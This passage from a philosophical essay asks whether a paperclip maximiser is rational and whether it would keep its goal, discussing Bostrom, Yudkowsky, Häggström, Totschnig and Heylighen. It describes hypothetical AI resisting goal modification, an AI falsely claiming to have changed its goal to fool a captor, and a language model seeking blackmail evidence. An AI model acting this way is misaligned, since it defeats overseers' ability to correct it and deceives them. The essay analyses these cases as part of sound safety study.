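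This lets deliberation start even with a single end, but doesn't give it a direction. A clerk who had to decide which wires count as paperclips would exclude the weak ones, because she wants paperclips to hold papers together. The maximiser doesn't want paperclips for any further purpose, so it has no such reason to exclude any. It could pick a definition arbitrarily, as Schmidtz thinks Kate may have to pick a career when her reasons don't settle the choice. But Kate can expect to grow into her choice and learn more about what suits her, while the maximiser would only use its definition to count paperclips.

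The machine might notice that people invented paperclips to hold their papers together, and conclude that something is a paperclip only if somebody can use it. It would then need to keep some of the city's people alive. But it would still only be deciding what counts as a paperclip, and it would value the people only as users of paperclips.

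## Whether a paperclip maximiser would change its goal

For the people a paperclip maximiser could affect, whether it would keep its goal matters more than whether it is rational. The first question is about what the machine would do, so people who disagree about the word "rational" can still agree on the answer. The answer depends on whether a highly intelligent machine could have such a goal at all, and on whether it would keep the goal as it learned more.

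### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less every point on the graph is a possible agent. It is only "more or less" every point because a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

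Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He chose this narrow meaning because he wants to work out how powerful machines would behave. Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays could be very intelligent in this sense, whether or not Parfit is right to call him irrational.

The thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. Even if believing an act is wrong always gives an agent some motive not to do it, a machine could have a stronger standing desire for paperclips. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever forming that belief, or have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like our beliefs and desires.

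In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could work towards, there is a possible agent that pursues it. This excludes goals like making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form is that the agent also needn't be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, because pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

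Someone might believe the strong form because, if aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. According to the strong form, a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at this as we would be. The strong form would be false if the machine could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot about how pointless they are, and that blind spot also made it worse at thinking about other things.

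Neither form implies that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximiser. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that a similar thesis by Stuart Armstrong has two possible readings. It may mean that nearly every combination of high intelligence and motivation is possible, or that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Examples of possible machines support only the first, weaker reading. They also don't show that a machine whose initial goal was to make paperclips would still have that goal a year later.

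### Why the machine would refuse to switch

Suppose engineers offer the maximiser an upgrade that would make it want cakes instead of paperclips. It will make 1,000 more paperclips if it keeps its goal, or 5,000 cakes and no more paperclips if it switches. It still wants paperclips when it decides, so it compares the two futures only by the number of paperclips in them. It therefore refuses the upgrade, and would refuse however many cakes it could make.

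Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, is an agent's tendency to keep its current goals. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to commit murder. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he could foresee that more people would die if he took it.

The argument applies only to final ends, so the machine will still stop seeking steel if aluminium turns out to make more paperclips. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can copy itself, preserving the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A maximiser could let someone delete it if enough copies with the same goal carried on.

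The machine would risk losing its goal if it expected to make more paperclips by doing so. Suppose an upgrade would double its output to 2,000 paperclips but had a 10% chance of turning it into a cake maximiser. The machine would take the risk, because the upgrade's expected value is 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 paperclips, compared with 1,000 without it. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality gives an agent a bias towards preserving its intrinsic desires, even if we select those desires at random. This bias doesn't guarantee that the agent will preserve them.

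The machine could also lose its goal by accident. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains that the argument concerns an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function and is intelligent enough to predict which actions would alter that function. A maximiser that failed to foresee the effect of an upgrade might install it and end up wanting cakes instead of paperclips, and it would then resist any attempt to change its goal back.

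The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

On this answer, a paperclip maximiser by definition never gives up paperclips for something worthier. But engineers can't use the definition to tell whether they have built one, because a machine that would one day switch from paperclips to ecosystems might behave exactly like a paperclip maximiser for years.

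### Which goal scores the future

The machine's refusal to switch goals also depends on its using today's goal to judge tomorrow's results. Suppose it will make 10 paperclips on Monday whatever it decides, and any switch takes effect at midnight. On Tuesday it will make 1,000 paperclips if it has kept its goal, or 5,000 cakes if it has switched. The table shows how three machines with different designs would score each option on Monday, with one point for each paperclip or cake that counts.

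| What the machine counts | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on both days | 1,010 | 10 |
| Monday's results only, by Monday's goal | 10 | 10 |
| Each day's results, by that day's goal | 1,010 | 5,010 |

A machine that counts only Monday's results has no reason to prefer either switching or keeping its goal. But it would also plan badly, since it would have no reason to order steel on Monday for use on Tuesday. A machine that scores each day by that day's goal would switch to cakes, and would do even better by switching to something easier. If its goal became grains of sand, it could score trillions of points for sand that already exists. Only the machine that counts paperclips on both days matches the maximiser described so far, whose goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist.

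Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require even a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal. They say that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. A maximiser that abandoned its goal would stop making paperclips, but by then it would no longer have the goal of making them.

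Critics reply that the machine makes its mistake on Monday, when it decides to switch goals. It still wants as many paperclips as possible at that point, and it knows that switching will result in fewer. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it, just as ordering steel is.

Each side has a point, because two different standards are involved. On the wide-scope version of means-end coherence, an agent can always comply by giving up its end. If the machine drops its end all at once, it never has the end while failing to intend the means. If it merely plans on Monday morning to drop the end at midnight, it is incoherent all day. Expected utility maximisation is stricter. Under this standard, dropping the goal is one more available action, and the machine that counts paperclips on both days scores that action at 10 instead of 1,010.

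Southan and colleagues may well be right that an agent can abandon a goal without being incoherent, but that is little comfort to people threatened by a paperclip maximiser. Whether the machine keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates possible futures. If it evaluates them by its present goal, it will keep that goal, whether or not rationality requires it to.

### When switching makes more paperclips

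Even a paperclip maximiser would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines that it is captured by a more powerful machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. The captor can read the maximiser's goal directly from its code, and orders it to adopt the captor's goal instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser expects more paperclips if it obeys, so it rewrites its own goal.

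If the captor could not read the maximiser's code, the maximiser would do better to claim that it had changed its goal, collect the heap and go on making paperclips.

In a note, Häggström adds that the example works under both causal and evidential decision theory but seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach. That approach is motivated partly by the idea that an agent could make itself immune to blackmail. If the captor can predict that the maximiser will refuse whatever the threat, the captor gains nothing by threatening. So even when a machine has a fixed goal and complete information, whether it would switch can depend on an unsettled question about how to choose means.

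Bostrom lists less dramatic reasons for an agent to change its final goals:

- *To be trusted.* A steel company might refuse to deal with a machine that would break any contract for one more paperclip. If others can inspect its goals, the machine might adopt keeping its promises as a further final goal.
- *To please or frustrate others.* Other agents may care what the machine wants, and may reward or punish it accordingly.
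- *To satisfy a goal about goals.* An agent may want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion, for example.
- *To save storage.* If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision, the agent may delete it.

A goal about goals would give an agent a direct reason to change its goals, but the maximiser has no such goal. The other reasons would lead it to change only if the change led to more paperclips, and none of them involves finding out that paperclips aren't worth making.

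### One kind of intelligence or two

Many people expect that a superintelligent machine would make that discovery. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop this thought into an objection to a common argument that AI might wipe out humanity. The argument's first premise is that people could realistically build a superintelligent AI, which they would be unable to control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

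Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escapes human control must have general intelligence, which includes reasoning about goals, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the premises can't be combined.

Müller and Cannon support this with the example of programs that play Go better than any human. Such a program isn't dangerous, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about more than the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a machine capable of that thought would never go on to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first thought but rule out the second.

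They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who keeps rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But this example counts against their view, because the general gives up the battle for the sake of the war and needn't ask whether there should be a war. A Go machine could likewise widen its view whenever that would help it win and stop where it wouldn't, so the stopping point isn't arbitrary.

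Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a superintelligent machine might end up keeping a bizarre goal. Häggström responds to each:

1. *It can't reflect on its goals.* He rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that people can.
2. *It can reflect on them but doesn't.* He expects that it sometimes would, though how often may depend on its design.
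3. *It reflects on them but never revises them.* He thinks this is nearly right, apart from special cases such as the ultimatum.
4. *It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones.* He rules this out too, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Müller and Cannon reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But humans are only one kind of intelligent agent, so the human example shows that an intelligent agent can change its goals in this way, not that every intelligent agent would.

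Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that they say the Go machine can't have, including that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that the machine can consider this thought, and that whether it would accept it depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, because the number of wins is one of the things being held equal, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to accept it. If it means more suffering and less pleasure, the machine may well agree and still carry on, because its only goal is to win at Go.

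Häggström admits that his reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts it, but he doesn't think anyone can rule it out. If it holds, his reply to Lindenfors is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips.

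The machine's new goal might not suit us either. If pleasure were objectively the only moral good, the machine might turn everything, including us, into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all goals. On the orthogonality thesis, such paths can end almost anywhere, while on the Tall Order they all end at the goal that morality prescribes. One possibility between these extremes is that the paths end at a moderate number of goals, and a machine's starting point determines which one it reaches. A paperclip maximiser might then drift towards a different goal, but nobody knows which.

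Yudkowsky's description of the paperclip maximiser suggests why moral argument might not change its goal. People who argue about values ask which are better justified, whereas the maximiser only calculates how many paperclips would result from each action, including rewriting its own code, which is a purely factual question. It needn't think that human life has little value, or that paperclips are better justified than kindness, because it never uses such judgements to choose anything. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence against human values, since ignoring a moral argument doesn't refute it.

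### Would it ask what its goal is for?

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would consider that question. The "finality argument" is his name for the reasoning behind the refusal to switch goals, and he accepts that its defenders have plausible answers to two obvious objections. One objection is that people do change the direction of their lives, but that may be partly because evolution has left us with muddled goals. The other is that a machine that never reconsiders its goal seems stupid, but we may be judging it by purely human standards.

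Totschnig's own objection is that such a machine would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore look for values and adopt a goal that they supported. He thinks it would change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but it relies on a doubtful inference from what the machine understands to how it chooses. A machine could know everything about how people justify their goals and still choose its actions by how many paperclips they would produce. He replies that people who imagine such a machine are picturing today's narrow software, such as a self-driving car that can learn only about traffic. But teaching the car history and ethics wouldn't by itself change how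 it chooses where to drive. And if an agent's values come from its own will, the maximiser might find that its will is to make paperclips.

Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, but also that we can't hope for a powerful machine that serves us faithfully forever.

### When the picture of the world changes

Totschnig has a better argument, which doesn't require the machine to care about justification. A machine defines its goal in terms of its picture of the world, and learning can change that picture. When an agent changes its ontology, meaning its account of what kinds of things exist, it may have to translate its goal into the new ontology. Bostrom mentions this problem in a note that refers to a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc.

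If chemists in 1750 had built a machine to produce as much phlogiston as possible, and the machine had studied fire, it would have discovered that phlogiston doesn't exist. It couldn't simply keep its goal, because the goal doesn't refer to anything. It could conclude that every action scores zero. Or it could ask what its makers would have wanted if they had known about oxygen, which might lead it to produce oxygen, heat or nothing at all. Totschnig compares this to the long-running dispute over whether to read an old constitution as its drafters understood it or as they would have understood it if they had known what we know.

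Paperclips are less likely to turn out not to exist, but they could cause the same trouble. Suppose the maximiser's first model of the world treats "paperclip" as a basic kind of object. It then learns physics, and its new model contains only particles and fields, so it has to decide which arrangements of particles are paperclips. It could translate "paperclip" as a piece of steel wire with a certain shape, or as any small object that grips paper by its own springiness, and both translations fit every paperclip it has seen so far.

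The machine would make 1,000 steel clips if it adopted the steel translation and 3,000 plastic ones if it adopted the gripping translation. If it counts only steel clips, the steel translation scores 1,000 and the gripping translation scores 0. If it counts everything that grips, the scores are 1,000 and 3,000. Each translation scores higher by its own count, so the machine can't choose between them using the calculation that kept it from switching to cakes.

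The machine could treat this as ordinary uncertainty. If it thought each translation equally likely to be what its goal meant all along, plastic clips would have an expected score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,500, and steel clips would score 1,000 either way. So it would make plastic ones. But this assumes that the goal already had a definite meaning, and it may not have.

The philosopher Steve Petersen, whom Totschnig discusses, suggests that engineers might make the goal more precise by specifying the objects' alloy, shape and size, to a certain tolerance, without using the word "paperclip". Totschnig replies that this could leave the same problem, because technical terms also depend on scientific theories. The metre, for example, is defined by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, so a machine that revised its theory of light might have to reinterpret its measurements.

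Totschnig concludes that nobody can predict how a superhuman machine would end up understanding its goal, and that this amounts to the machine choosing its own goal. That goes too far. When people learned that bread is made of atoms, they went on baking much the same bread. Similarly, a maximiser that aims to keep its goal will presumably reinterpret it in the way that changes it least, and most of what it then makes will look like paperclips to us. But in situations very unlike any the machine has met, it may be unclear which interpretation is closest to the old goal, and a superintelligent machine could create many such situations.

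Totschnig quotes a passage from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom also expects that an AI might go through "ontological crises". Bostrom hopes that the AI could gradually come to better understand an essentially unchanging final value, but says it is still an open question how to achieve this.

Learning can force the maximiser to make a decision about its goal that the goal doesn't settle. This is the most convincing reason to doubt that the goal would stay exactly the same. But nothing in this problem would make the machine kinder, and people in a city would be little better off if it stripped the city for plastic instead of steel.

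### What a fixed goal might cost

If the maximiser does keep its goal, doing so might make it worse at thinking about everything else, as Deutsch's theory of thinking suggests. A rival with wider interests might then outdo it, even at making paperclips.

A paperclip maximiser has reason to study whatever leads to more paperclips, even if it has no curiosity. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who expects it to neglect electromagnetism, and make fewer paperclips as a result, is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the machine does.

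Nobody can tell in advance which studies will prove useful, so a machine that investigated only what already looked useful would miss a lot. But a machine can know that open-ended research is useful on average, just as a company can fund research without knowing what its scientists will find. Without changing its final end, it could spend a tenth of its time on whatever puzzles seemed most interesting, invent new subgoals as it went along, and drop any that didn't help.

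The machine also doesn't need to avoid thinking about whether paperclips matter. It can follow the arguments as far as they go, since it doesn't choose its actions by their conclusions. If so, it has no gap in its reasoning that could impair its thinking about other subjects. This supports the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, at least for a machine with this design, though it doesn't show how anyone could build one.

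Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that such a design couldn't work in the real world, because intelligence and values aren't separable there. In living things they evolved together. A bitter taste is both a bad experience and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Animals' values filter for what is relevant, so they mostly notice dangers and opportunities and largely ignore the rest.

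Heylighen argues that without such filters, an agent faces the frame problem, meaning that it can't examine everything that might be relevant. Even in chess, a player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. A maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would face a task no possible computer could finish, because it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, every way of dealing with each, and how these measures might interfere with one another.

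He thinks that large language models avoid this problem because learning from enormous amounts of human writing gives them human values along with knowledge. If someone asks one to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will look for plausible next steps. Even if it had learned how to turn living tissue into paperclips, he says, it would never propose using people as raw material. Forcing it to pursue only paperclip production would make it less flexible and creative, and more likely to exploit loopholes in its goal.

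Heylighen is right that no agent can find the best possible plan by checking every alternative, but a maximiser could be dangerous without the best possible plan. Chess programs use rough estimates of which positions are promising instead of examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and they beat every human player while pursuing a single fixed goal. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could learn to pay attention to rust and ignore sunspots because doing so had led to more paperclips in the past, and its many other filters could all serve the same goal.

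The argument about language models is also less reassuring than Heylighen suggests. Human writing contains cruelty and scheming as well as decency, and a model that can predict all of it has learned how villains plan. Heylighen acknowledges that a model trying to save a user's job might look for evidence to blackmail the user's boss. He expects that further training can prevent such obvious wrongs, but the model wouldn't need that training if the values it absorbs from human writing reliably ruled out harmful steps.

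Heylighen's argument is also narrower than the orthogonality thesis. He describes how animals and present-day language models came to have their values, which can't show that no possible mind is different, so his argument doesn't refute the weak form of the thesis. It would count against the strong form if machines with one goal turned out to be worse at pursuing it than machines with many goals. Heylighen gives reasons to expect this for a language model whose developers force a single goal on it, but those reasons are weaker for a machine that learned all its shortcuts while pursuing that goal from the start.

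## Which definition is more coherent

People could agree about everything a paperclip maximiser would do and still disagree about whether to call it rational. One way to choose between the three definitions is to ask whether each is coherent, that is, whether it works as a rule for using the word.

A definition can do this without matching ordinary speech exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds of definition. A descriptive definition of "know" has to fit how people use the word. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning, as when someone calls any rational, imaginative, experiencing being a "raimex". An explication, in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's sense, keeps some central uses of a word and changes others to suit a purpose. The three definitions of "rational" are best read as explications.

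Division shows how a definition can be inconsistent or fail to cover a case. If we define y/x as the number z for which y = x × z, then 0/0 would be both 2 and 3, because 0 = 0 × 2 and 0 = 0 × 3. It would follow that 2 equals 3. Requiring that x is not 0 makes the definition consistent but leaves 0/0 undefined.

A definition of "rational" can fail in either of these ways and in at least two others, so there are four tests:

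- *Consistency:* it never implies that the same agent both is and isn't rational in the same respect.
- *Definite verdicts:* we can use it to tell whether, or how far, a particular agent is rational.
- *Self-application:* people can apply it to their own decision to adopt it without contradicting themselves.
- *Selectivity:* it doesn't count everything as rational, or nothing.

A definite verdict can allow more than one action. If two methods would each make 100 paperclips, for example, "use either" is a definite verdict. This conflicts with a widespread view, described in *Two Concepts of Rationality* (2010), that rationality dictates what to think and do and leaves no room for choice.

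### Five agents

The definitions are easier to compare when we apply them to the same cases:

- A paperclip maximiser tests its methods and gives up the ones that fail.
- A careless maximiser is certain that method B works, and throws away every report from its factory. The reports show that B has never made a paperclip.
- A plumber who will retire in 20 working days turns down a training course. The course would take 5 days and make her 10% faster afterwards.
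- A scholar of medicine wants a long life and follows all the latest research. He knows which tablets would keep him alive, but he never takes them.
- A man has wanted all his life to ruin the family that cheated his father. His niece argues that revenge isn't worth having, and he gives it up.

| | Optimal-pursuit | Reasons-based | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser that tests its methods | Rational | Not rational about its end | Not rational about its end |
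| Careless maximiser | Rational, given its certainty | Not rational | Not rational |
| Plumber | Rational | Rational | Rational if she would still listen to objections |
| Scholar | Not rational | Rational in his beliefs but not his actions | Rational |
| Man who gives up revenge | Depends on his other goals | Rational if the criticism was good | Rational |

The reasons-based verdicts assume a value-based theory of reasons. On a desire-based theory, the maximiser that tests its methods would count as rational.

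That maximiser does badly on the reasons-based definition because it pursues an end without good reason, and on the growth definition because it never lets objections to that end make a difference. Another machine could have only the first fault. It would be open to criticism, since a good argument would make it give up paperclips. But it still wouldn't respond well to reasons if it had misjudged every argument it had heard so far.

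The careless maximiser counts as rational on the optimal-pursuit definition because of the words "given its beliefs". It is certain that method B will work, so it expects 200 paperclips whatever the report contains and expects to gain nothing by reading it. If it gave B only a 0.4 chance of working, throwing away a free and reliable report would be a mistake by its own calculation. The natural response is to call the machine epistemically irrational and keep the definition. Someone who wants the definition to rule the machine out could replace "its beliefs" with "the beliefs its evidence supports".

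The plumber is right to refuse the course. With the 15 days she would have left after it, she could do the equivalent of 16.5 days' work at her present speed, compared with 20 if she skips it. The growth definition is more plausible if it requires only openness, and her refusal then needn't count against her, as long as she would listen to someone who found a mistake in her arithmetic.

The scholar is a harder case for the growth definition. He constantly tests and improves his ideas, yet he is in much the same position as the guest who stayed in the burning hotel. A comparison from the blog Astral Codex Ten helps to explain his case. A prospector with a mysterious knack for finding diamonds may be more useful to a mining company than a geologist, but others can learn the geologist's theory and build on it, which they can't do with a knack. The growth definition is about how well someone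 develops ideas, which the scholar does well. A defender could add that a rational agent must also act on its conclusions, but that would mean adding means-end coherence, which is part of the rival account.

On the optimal-pursuit definition, whether it is rational for the man to give up revenge depends on what else he wants. If he also wants to be close to his niece and live quietly, giving up revenge may serve his goals very well. If revenge is his only final end, deciding to abandon it is a mistake, just as it would be a mistake for the maximiser to give up paperclips for cakes.

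The reasons-based and growth definitions differ about him if we change the story. Suppose his lifelong aim was to free an innocent prisoner, and his niece talked him out of it with a clever but bad argument. He listened carefully, looked for flaws and found none. He was fully open to criticism, but he gave up an aim he had excellent reason to keep.

### How the definitions do on each test

*Consistency.* Each definition is consistent once we settle what its key words mean. "Reasons" could mean all the reasons there are or only those the agent's evidence makes available. If we allowed both readings at once, the man who drinks petrol believing it is gin would be both rational and irrational. "Growth" could mean growing or being open to growth. The optimal-pursuit definition already prevents a similar confusion by including the words "given its beliefs".

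But one version of the optimal-pursuit definition has trouble with an Omega that fills the opaque box only if you are irrational. The case is odd but consistent for causal decision theorists. They consider it rational to take both boxes, so anyone who does finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000. They consider it irrational to take only the opaque box, so anyone who does gets $1 million.

Evidential decision theorists can't give a consistent answer. If taking one box is irrational, it pays $1 million and is the better choice, so it is rational. If it is rational, it pays nothing and taking both boxes is better, so it is irrational. They should probably conclude that no such Omega could exist, just as no villager could shave all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves.

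The optimal-pursuit definition gives the most definite verdicts, provided we know the agent's goals and beliefs and have settled on a theory of choice. Judging the man who gives up revenge, for example, depends heavily on knowing his goals.

People who disagree about what is worth pursuing will reach different verdicts using the reasons-based definition. Some of them may try to settle the matter by defining a good reason as one that would move a fully rational agent. Circular definitions aren't always faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of powers, which mathematicians can define with two equations:

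m⁰ = 1

mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m

The second equation explains each power by a smaller one, so applying it repeatedly eventually leads to m⁰. If we explain "rational" by "reason" and "reason" by "rational", we never reach a similar stopping point.

The growth definition is easy to apply to someone who won't listen to anybody. It is harder to use it to compare a machine that will reconsider anything except its end with one that will reconsider its end but resists changing its beliefs about steel.

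If we apply the optimal-pursuit definition to itself, people should adopt whichever definition best serves their goals, and that might be a different one. If someone offered the paperclip maximiser a million paperclips to judge everyone by the growth definition, accepting would be rational by the optimal-pursuit definition. This isn't a contradiction, because switching definitions can serve a goal, just as the best way to fall asleep may be to stop thinking about how to do it.

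A defender of the reasons-based definition might say that anyone who argues against it is already offering reasons, and so relies on it. Steven Pinker made a similar reply when Howard Gardner criticised his book on rationality, and Astral Codex Ten complains that this feels like cheating. The complaint seems fair, because giving reasons doesn't commit a critic to one definition of "rational".

The growth definition has caused the most argument on this point, because Bartley wanted rationalists to hold even their own rationalism open to criticism. The Popperian Podcast (2025) quotes his account of a paradox due to John Post. Let A be the claim that every position is open to criticism, and let B be the claim that A is open to criticism. Then:

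1. A implies B, so anyone who shows that B is false also shows that A is false.
2. But showing that A is false is a way of criticising A, which proves that A is open to criticism, as B claims.
3. So any successful argument against B would prove B, and B is not open to criticism.
4. There is therefore a position that is not open to criticism, and A is false.

This assumes that a claim is open to criticism only if somebody could show that it is false. It seems more natural to use a weaker reading, on which a claim is open to criticism if people are willing to examine it, even if no objection could succeed. A bridge can likewise be open to inspection even if it has no cracks. Philosophers are still debating the matter, and Cíntora's *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (2024) criticizes a recent contribution.

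In *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, Hauptli (1991) asks what would happen if a criticism of Bartley's position succeeded. Rationalists who refused to give up the position would be holding it dogmatically. If they gave it up, they would no longer be committed to examining the argument that had persuaded them, so they would not be accepting that argument tentatively, as Bartley requires. Bartley himself had compared this possibility to a democracy voting to abolish democracy.

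Hauptli concludes that rationalists should abandon Bartley's position, at least in its present form. But someone who stops believing that everything should be open to criticism can still keep most things open, including the argument that changed their mind. The growth definition is also more modest than Bartley's rule. It defines an agent as rational *to the extent* that the agent keeps its ideas open to criticism, so a single exception wouldn't refute it.

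*Selectivity.* The optimal-pursuit definition passes this test only if an agent's goals are more than its choices. Otherwise, everything would count as maximising something. *Delineating The Reasonable And Rational For Humans* (2014) reports that the economist Amartya Sen lists internal consistency among the common views of rational choice. On that view, we compare a person's choices with one another and ignore motives and objectives, so the view can't supply the facts about goals that the optimal-pursuit definition needs.

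Astral Codex Ten raises a related worry about the slogan that rationality is systematised winning. If being rational just means using whatever works, nobody could oppose it, but it is "vacuous to be in favor of it". The definition avoids this problem by judging particular choices, so the scholar fails it even though he is in favour of living longer.

If there were no good reasons for anything, the reasons-based definition could not distinguish rational agents from irrational ones. Depending on how we read it, either every agent would count as rational, because there would be no reasons they failed to respond to, or no agent would, because there would be no reasons to respond to.

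The growth definition could count too many people as rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a prize-winning essay that argued Christians were critical rationalists because they had discussed their religious experiences and developed their views at Church councils. Agassi suggests that we need to distinguish effective methods of criticism from ineffective ones. That would help, but the definition would then depend on a standard for effective criticism, which someone has to specify.

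### Is the dispute only about a word?

The maximiser behaves the same way whichever definition we choose, so the choice may seem pointless. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers recalls William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, but they have nothing left to argue about once they notice that "goes round" has two meanings. He goes round the squirrel if this means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

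Chalmers offers a method for finding out whether a dispute is like this:

1. Stop using the disputed word.
2. Look for something the two sides still disagree about, which is part of what they were disagreeing about before.
3. If there is something, the dispute was not only about the word. If there isn't, it probably was.

People who disagree about what something is can replace the disputed word with several new ones. For example, "rational₁" could mean choosing what best serves one's goals given one's beliefs, "rational₂" could mean responding to good reasons, and "rational₃" could mean keeping one's ideas open to criticism. An economist who calls the maximiser rational and a philosopher who denies it may agree that it is rational₁ but neither rational₂ nor fully rational₃. They are arguing only about a word if they also agree about what the maximiser will do, what it ought to do and what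 sort of machines people should build.

Others would still disagree. Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligent machine to reconsider a bizarre goal, and Häggström doesn't. Deutsch's comparison with stagnant cultures suggests that protecting one goal from criticism would eventually damage a machine's other thinking, but this may be false. Both disagreements can be stated without the word "rational". As Chalmers stresses, the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between some people and a substantive one between others.

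A desire-based theorist and a value-based theorist can also disagree about whether the maximiser has a reason to spare the city, and this disagreement is harder to restate. Chalmers describes a similar problem for a Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about which acts are right. If we forbid them to use "right", they will talk about what people ought to do. If we also forbid "ought" and every other moral word, they may have no way to express their disagreement, even though it still seems real. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock. He acknowledges that some moral subjectivists would say that people who agree on all the non-moral facts are only disagreeing about words.

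If we knew how the maximiser thinks, what it will do and what it has reason to do, we wouldn't seem to be missing anything. Someone might claim that "rational" is a fundamental concept too, so that there is a further fact about which of the three new words refers to real rationality, but it is hard to see what this fact could be.

### Power, praise and advice

Yudkowsky argues that redefining words can't make a dangerous machine safer. Some philosophers favour "thick" definitions of intelligence, on which an agent counts as intelligent only if its ends are reasonable. But a definition designed to exclude the paperclip maximiser wouldn't change its behaviour or power. Yudkowsky replies that if a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures for collecting a star's energy, it doesn't matter for AI alignment whether we call it intelligent.

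Calling a maximiser irrational doesn't make it any less able to strip a city, so a thick definition of "rational" can't show that such a machine is impossible or harmless. But this doesn't show that the optimal-pursuit definition is better, because calling the machine rational doesn't change its power either. Yudkowsky himself presents the orthogonality thesis as a description of which machines are possible, and says that it implies nothing in favour of making paperclips.

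People also use "rational" to praise and to advise. Someone who tells a friend that the rational thing is to sell the house is usually recommending that the friend sell it. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain why disputes over such words can be worth having. They discuss a radio debate, described by the philosopher Peter Ludlow, about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the 20th century. Both sides in the debate knew his speed and which races he had won. The two sides used "athlete" differently, but they also disagreed about how people should use it, perhaps because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of recognition.

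Even a dispute over the word "spicy" can matter. In another of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, Oscar and Callie taste the same chilli and agree about how it tastes, but only Oscar calls it spicy. Cooks tend to stop adding spice to a dish once they call it spicy, so Callie has a reason to resist the word.

A definition of "rational" can therefore fail by leading people to praise the wrong things. Suppose a school awards a prize for rationality using the optimal-pursuit definition. The prize might go to a pupil who has cheated all the others out of their pocket money and never been caught. The teachers could call it a prize for cunning instead, but if they keep calling it a prize for rationality, the other pupils may conclude that cheating is sensible.

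This supports a thick definition for some purposes, but the other definitions can mislead people too. Under the growth definition, the prize might go to someone like the scholar who never takes his tablets. Under the reasons-based definition, the winner would depend on the teachers' views about what is worth doing, and they might call a pupil irrational just for wanting to be a clown. The word "rational" can also give people false expectations about machines. People may expect the maximiser to blunder if they hear that it is irrational, or to be wise if they hear that it is supremely rational.

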